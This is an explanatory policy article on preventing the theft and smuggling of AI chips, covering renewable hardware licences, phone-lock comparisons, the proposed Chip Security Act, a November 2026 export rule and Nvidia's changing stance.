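An earlier check could take place when the owner installs the driver, the software through which a computer uses a GPU. The driver could send the GPU's ID to the maker's server, which would not activate a listed chip. But the driver runs on the owner's computer, so a determined owner could tamper with it or keep the machine offline. A check in the GPU's own firmware would be harder to avoid and could stop a listed chip from working.

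If the chips have no lock, a thief only needs enough buyers who don't check the list. Suppose a thief has 400 chips and 90% of the market checks the list. If the other 10% wants at least 400 chips, the thief can still sell them all, perhaps at a discount. Foreign buyers may also pay more. Olaf Groth, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC News that Nvidia chips sell abroad for about twice the US price.

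The list also needs protection against false reports. A dishonest owner could sell a chip and then report it stolen. Whoever runs the list should require a police report and give the current holder a way to contest the entry.

### The evidence from phones

Mobile phones have had both lists and locks for years. When a customer reports a phone stolen, the network operator can block its IMEI, a 15-digit identity number, and share the number with other operators. A blocked phone still works where operators ignore the shared list, as many in China do. In October 2025, London's police said they had broken up a network suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year.

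Apple's Activation Lock, introduced in September 2013, doesn't depend on the operators. An erased iPhone won't work again until it contacts Apple's servers and the user enters the previous owner's password. New York's attorney general published police figures for the six months before and after the launch. iPhone robberies fell by 38% in San Francisco, and iPhone thefts fell by 24% in London. Samsung phones lacked a comparable lock for most of that time, and robberies of them rose by 12% in San Francisco and thefts by 3% in London.

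The contrast between the brands suggests that the lock deterred thieves, though some may have switched to other phones. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The later smuggling shows that stolen phones still had some value, for instance as parts.

| Safeguard | Who can block the device | What enforces the block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked handset list | Network operators, after a report | The phone networks | Countries whose operators ignore the list |
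| Activation lock | The owner | The phone and the maker's server | Resale as parts, and stolen passwords |
| Renewable chip licence | The maker or a government | The chip | Attacks on the chip, and leaked signing keys |

The comparison with phones works much better for theft than for diversion, because a phone's owner wants the lock. In the Supermicro case, the company that allegedly sent the servers on to China had bought them itself. If the servers had been locked with an owner's password, the company could have passed it on. To stop diversion, someone other than the owner has to be able to withhold permission.

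AI chips are also easier to isolate than phones, because they can do useful work inside a private data centre, while a phone loses most of its value without a network. A $30,000 chip justifies a much more expensive attempt to break the lock, especially if the same method then works on thousands of others.

### A licence that runs out

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator would have to renew periodically. A security module on the chip would block it from operating if the licence or the firmware was out of date. A simple version could work like this:

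1. During manufacture, the maker permanently stores the licence issuer's public key in the module.
2. When a renewal is due, the module sends the issuer a signed request containing the chip's ID and a new random number.
3. The issuer checks the stolen-chip list and the chip registry. If it finds no problem, it signs a licence that contains the chip's ID, the random number, a licence number and an expiry date.
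4. The module checks the signature, the ID and the random number. It also rejects the licence if its number isn't higher than the last one.
5. If the licence expires, the module slows the chip, cuts its fast links to other chips or stops it altogether.

An expiry date doesn't work if the owner can change the time. The owner controls the server's clock, and a clock inside the chip stops without power unless it has a battery. The issuer could instead license hours of operation, so that a 30-day licence becomes 720 hours. The module would need a counter that can only go up and that keeps its value without power. It should record each hour before the hour begins, so that the owner can't recover time by cutting the power. But the counter stops when the chip is off, so a chip stolen with 700 hours left would still have 700 hours after a year in storage.

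The issuer's signing key needs even more protection. Anyone who copied it could license every chip, and if the issuer lost its only copy, every chip would eventually stop. One remedy is to divide the key among five organisations so that any three can issue a licence together. If each organisation has an independent 5% chance of having its share stolen, the chance that an attacker gets at least three is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. The same calculation applies if shares are lost instead of stolen.

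#### When a lawful owner goes offline

A lawful owner doesn't need a permanent connection. If chips renew a 30-day licence every week, an owner whose connection fails has at least 23 days to restore it. Staff at an isolated data centre could carry the requests out and the licences back on a storage device. But a chip stolen while running would also have 23 to 30 days of use left. A shorter licence would stop it sooner but give the lawful owner less time to repair a fault.

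Rare failures become a problem in large clusters. If each of 10,000 chips has a one-in-10,000 chance of missing its renewal, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. A single slow chip can hold up a training job that all 10,000 share, so the system has to renew early and retry after a failure. Gradually slowing chips at expiry would also do less harm than stopping them, for instance in a hospital.

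A simpler method could stop thieves who rob trucks and warehouses. The maker could ship each chip locked and unlock it once, after the buyer confirms delivery. The thieves in Oakland and Guarulhos would then have stolen chips that had never worked. This method needs no secure clock, and a later outage couldn't stop a chip that was already activated. But a buyer could still activate the chips and resell them to China.

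### Would a licence remove the reward?

Supporters of renewable licences want to make diversion pointless as well as illegal. CNAS argues that if chips could enforce limits themselves, governments could replace some broad export bans with narrower rules for particular users and uses.

The licence could hurt smugglers even if it didn't work on every chip. Suppose a smuggler buys a chip for $30,000 and resells it for $60,000. If half of all smuggled chips soon stopped working and buyers knew this, the resale price would fall to about $30,000 and the profit would disappear. A thief, who paid nothing for the chip, would still make $30,000. A partly effective licence would therefore discourage smuggling more than theft.

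That calculation assumes that the licence fails on some chips and holds on others, but one weakness could affect a whole generation. For example, in 2021 Nvidia limited the speed at which its new RTX 3060 graphics card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks, the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. A licence for export-controlled chips would also have to resist a government, which the mining limit was never meant to do.

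CNAS acknowledges that chip makers would first have to harden their security features against physical attacks. In January 2024, it estimated that leading firms could do this in 18 months to four years. The later attacks on Intel's and AMD's attestation keys suggest that 18 months was optimistic. CNAS recommends starting with a firmware-based licence on chips bound for high-risk countries. Later chips would be permanently marked by any tampering, so inspectors could check for it. Eventually, chips might resist tampering well enough to need fewer inspections.

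### Who controls the switch?

In August 2025, Nvidia rejected the idea of building a way to disable chips into the hardware. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." David Reber, Nvidia's security chief, argued that such a mechanism would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He also rejected the comparison with phones, because phone owners choose and control features such as remote wiping.

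A renewable licence doesn't need a stop command that hackers could steal. But an attacker could stop every chip that depends on the issuer by keeping the issuer offline for longer than the licences last. The issuer's own government could also stop them by ordering the issuer to refuse renewals. A foreign hospital or bank might reasonably worry about both.

Reber compared such controls to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the government's access while still using the encryption. The government eventually abandoned the project. The comparison is imperfect because a licence doesn't have to reveal any of the owner's data, but determined users could also escape the Clipper Chip's control while honest users remained subject to it.

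Nvidia's statement came days after China raised the same concern. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over possible backdoors in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. It cited American calls for chip tracking and claims by US experts that Nvidia already had mature technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that the H20 had a backdoor, and nobody has publicly shown one. Chinese authorities nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the chip.

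This gives critics only weak evidence that kill switches drive buyers away, because China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and might have discouraged H20 purchases anyway. It does show that even a proposal can give a foreign government an argument against American hardware. Some supporters of location checks have distanced themselves from remote disabling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for example, stresses that the pending Chip Security Act, by its own terms, does not require a kill switch, and that timing a chip's replies would not affect its performance.

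### Designs that limit misuse

The least intrusive design is a lock that only the owner can control. It could deter theft without giving the maker or a government power over the chip, which addresses much of Nvidia's objection. But it can't stop an owner who is involved in the smuggling.

If an outside issuer is necessary, the design can limit its power. If the issuer cannot cancel a licence early, an owner would have weeks of warning before a refusal took effect. The design can also divide the signing key, for example among five organisations, any three of which can renew a licence. A chip would then stop only if at least three refused. That reassures a foreign buyer only if some of the five are independent of the US government.

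In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider what rival countries would need before they could trust such controls. They warn that if one bloc supplied the security processor for another's chips, it could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict those chips. They suggest an open design that experts from both sides review, and detailed testing of about one in 1,000 finished devices. If a manufacturer had altered 1,000 devices, a random sample at that rate would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

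If the two blocs can't agree on one processor, each could supply its own. Both processors would follow the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an example, that this might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure protecting the part that compares the outputs. One bloc alone couldn't secretly authorise a forbidden use, but it could still stop the chip by making its processor give a different output.

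## Which checks are required, and what are the objections?

US law doesn't yet require anyone to check the location of every AI chip sold abroad. It makes each holder responsible for what they do with a chip, and officials can add conditions when they grant a licence. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in early December 2026, would require some form of checking.

### Who is liable after a sale?

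US export rules apply to a controlled chip wherever it goes. Suppose a US distributor lawfully sells 800 GPUs to a company in Malaysia, which resells them to a buyer in China. The Malaysian company needs a US licence for the shipment to China, even if it has never dealt with the US government. The distributor is liable for that shipment only if it had "knowledge" of the plan when it sold the GPUs. "Knowledge" includes being aware that diversion was highly probable.

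A company that later learns of a diversion commits an offence if it services, finances or transports goods it knows were exported illegally. Reporting the diversion to BIS is generally voluntary, though it can reduce a penalty. Exporters must keep records for five years, and a licence can add conditions, such as a ban on resale. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

These rules encourage sellers to ask questions before a sale but give them little reason to check where the chips are afterwards. A seller that checks and finds chips missing has to act on what it knows, while one that saw no warning signs and never checked has probably done nothing illegal.

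### The November 2026 rule

The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November adds a check before the sale. Advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, except in reported shipments to US companies and their subsidiaries. The rule also covers transfers within those countries, so a local resale can need a licence too. If the rule had been in force in 2024, and Company-1 in the Supermicro case was in one of the five countries, BIS could have examined the company before any servers arrived. False leases might have deceived BIS as well.

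The rule also covers chips that stay in place while their owner rents them to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. Data centres linked to work as a unified whole count together.

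A data centre that later starts renting to such customers needs a licence to do so, even if it bought its chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, data centres that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. An outsider would struggle to tell that work from AI training on the same GPUs, so the exception depends heavily on data centres being honest.

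BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be key issues, and thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Quiver's *Bipartisan Bill Huizenga's Chip Security Act to Combat AI Chip Smuggling*, a copy of a press release from the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga. In June, Huizenga proposed another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

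The June text from the U.S. House of Representatives covers AI chips already under export control, products that contain them and close equivalents, but only if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It leaves out ordinary central processors and network switch chips. Gaming cards like the RTX 5090s stolen in Brazil would probably fall outside it. The safeguard requirement applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so a chip already abroad would need no new safeguard until it next changed hands or crossed a border.

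The Commerce Department could accept any of these safeguards:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
- ping-based location verification
- another method, or a combination, that shows with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

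The statements, which the bill calls "attestations", are legal declarations, not the signed replies that chips give. A US company can use them only if it keeps continuous control of the chips, from operation to disposal. That suits a cloud company running its own data centre abroad. Supermicro could not have used such a statement for Company-1's servers, because it had sold them.

The three versions differ most in how soon they would require action and how much they would leave to Commerce. The March column is based on *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), which quotes the committee's text and compares it with the 2025 bill.

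| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First safeguards | Location verification within 180 days | One of several safeguards within a year | One of several within a year, in line with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Reports of possible diversion or tampering | Compulsory within 180 days | Compulsory under a rule due within a year | Optional part of a rule due within a year |
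| Study of stronger safeguards | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Adopting stronger safeguards | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate, within two years of the study | Commerce may require them, within two years of the study | Commerce may require them, within two years of the study |

The House bill of May 2025 would have required licence holders to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or had the wrong user. The 2026 versions describe a broader duty to report whenever a safeguard fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that stopped answering pings could therefore trigger a report. This would help when a chip's silence is hard to explain from location checks, but the June text says only that Commerce's rule "may" include the duty.

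If the president signed the June version on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to recommend safeguards to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and require the first safeguards by the end of 2027. Stronger safeguards might not come until the end of 2030. A violation would count as a violation of the main US export-control law and carry the same penalties.

Rehman also objects that the audits only have to be "periodic", which would allow inspectors to announce every visit and give a smuggler time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection fits the wording. Commerce could still require surprise visits in its own rules, and the dummy servers in the Supermicro case are a good reason to do so.

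The act now depends on the defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The text includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The negotiators may have changed details of the June version. The text was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to final votes in both chambers (Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026)). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the bill within days. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*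 (2026)).

### Can companies do it, and who pays?

The Semiconductor Industry Association has expressed doubts about the bill, and Rehman assumes its pressure is the main reason the deadlines became longer. But in Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could do the tracking. Foster co-sponsored the bill and Nvidia hasn't confirmed the conversation, so his account alone is modest evidence. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence for many overseas customers is better evidence that companies can collect location data at scale.

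The industry could reasonably object that nobody has tested a tracking system against smugglers in a large trial, so a company might be able to build one without knowing whether it will withstand them. The June text partly addresses this objection by requiring only techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law, and it does not direct Commerce to order hardware changes for location checks. Commerce could fall back on audits if pings turned out to be unreliable, but audits have failed before.

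The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, put the government's cost for the March version at $12 million through 2031, to pay for ten more BIS employees at an average of $240,000 a year each. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) also puts the new cost to private companies below $214 million a year, but this covers only companies that don't need a licence and would have to supply information. It leaves out what licensed exporters would spend on the safeguards, because the law doesn't count licence conditions as a new mandate. The figure therefore doesn't show that the whole system would be cheap.

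The cost per chip depends heavily on the safeguard. IAPS estimates that landmarks for a million chips would cost at most $12.50 per chip each year. If an audit costs $10,000 and is done every three months, a site with 1,000 chips would pay $40 per chip each year, while one with 16 chips would pay $2,500. The June text allows different safeguards for different regions and parties, so Commerce could spare small buyers the cost of audits by letting them use pings instead.

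### Privacy and new security holes

Customers may not want a foreign government to know where their chips are. A list of locations and users would reveal how much computing power each company has, which could interest competitors and spies. A ping reveals much less, because it shows only that the chip is on and roughly where it is, not what it is computing.

The 2025 bill would also have had Commerce study "workload verification", or checking what kind of work a chip is doing. The June text no longer mentions it. That text would require Commerce to explain how the rules apply in countries that restrict the export of data, and to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger safeguards. These provisions help, but they don't limit how long Commerce could keep the records or who else in the government could see them, both of which would probably matter to a foreign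 bank.

The security objection is strongest for isolated data centres, because a landmark can't ping a chip without an outside connection, and every connection gives attackers another possible way in. Audits would be safer for these data centres. The added risk is smaller for a data centre already on the internet, especially if the GPU only signs a random number and accepts no commands. The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and Commerce's later studies would have to consider whether each method introduces new weaknesses.

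### Would buyers go elsewhere?

Some honest buyers might choose a chip without tracking. The June text would let Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if other export powers had failed to deal with competition from untracked foreign chips. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Tracking could also benefit buyers, because Commerce could recommend looser export limits for chips that have it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes Mast arguing that the US needs confidence that its exports won't reach the Chinese military. If a government trusted the checks, it might approve sales it would otherwise refuse.

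An effective check would also end sales to smugglers. The high estimate in Tavenner's article implies a rate of 225,000 smuggled chips a year, which would be worth about $6.75 billion at $30,000 each. Chip companies would lose that revenue only if they couldn't sell the chips to other buyers, which seems unlikely while AI chips are scarce.

Chinese companies that can no longer get smuggled chips could rent computing power abroad instead. In his opening statement at the 3 December hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were already remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November rule responds directly to this problem. It still permits rentals below the threshold, and a customer could split its work among unconnected suppliers, but splitting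 the work would make it harder to train the largest models.

Another objection is that Chinese companies could buy more Chinese chips instead. Smuggled Nvidia chips compete with Huawei's, so stopping the smuggling would increase demand for Huawei's. Supply wouldn't immediately increase, because Huawei relied on a limited stock of TSMC dies and foreign memory for many of its processors. The objection will become more serious if Chinese factories catch up.

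### Who would follow the leads?

Even good checks achieve little if nobody investigates the results. CBO expects the ten additional employees to write rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. If they only followed leads, and each worked 220 days a year and spent five days per lead, together they could handle 440 leads a year. By comparison, 59,500 chips were silent in a single week in the earlier example of a million chips.

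BIS could reduce the number of leads by grouping chips by site. One unresponsive chip among 500 is probably broken, but 400 at the same address would justify a visit. BIS could also require companies to explain missing chips before an official gets involved. The optional reporting duty in the June text is therefore much more important than it looks, because without it BIS would have to find the missing chips itself. CBO predicts that very few additional people and companies would face penalties.

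BIS also has to enforce the November rule, which the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule brings new licence applications from five countries and from data centres around the world, so the same officials may face more applications and more leads at once. This seems the most serious objection, because better technology would add to the leads and the bill itself doesn't fund even the ten employees.

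### How Nvidia's position changed

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taiwan that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. He pointed out that the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons and wouldn't fit in a backpack. At the Senate hearing in December 2026, he said he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he still maintained the company had complied with export controls.

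*Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) says that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" and offers to share information with the government. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, along with a board committee on national security and export controls. In 2025 the company publicly resisted building controls into its chips. It now promotes Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect smuggling, though the software does not need a kill switch to do this.

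In a carefully worded defence, Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that "it believed" was diverting them or would do so. The legal standard is broader, because a company can be liable if it was aware of a high probability of diversion or deliberately avoided finding out. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating. Senators also questioned him about a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and he said he had never given that person confidential information. None of this proves that Nvidia broke the law, but it does explain why Congress is less willing than it was in 2025 to leave the checks to the seller.

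### China and the countries in between

Chinese officials have opposed the US controls since 2022, calling them an abuse of export rules to hold back Chinese companies. They also object to tracking on security grounds, and cited American proposals for it when they summoned Nvidia over the H20. China therefore has no reason to help BIS find a diverted chip, so the checks have to work in the countries that chips pass through on the way to China.

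Those countries want data centres and trade with both powers, but they also want to keep their access to American chips. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and at least 30 days' notice for exports and transhipments of advanced US AI chips. Singapore says it doesn't have to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but won't let companies use deception to evade them. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would go. It can prosecute such cases under its own fraud law without enforcing US export law.

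The November rule puts more pressure on these governments, because BIS will monitor whether countries tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in the US export system. Singapore was reviewing the rule in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Singapore may object to the exemption for US companies, since an American cloud provider there can now get chips more easily than a local competitor. Resentment could make local officials less willing to give American investigators the company records and site access they need.
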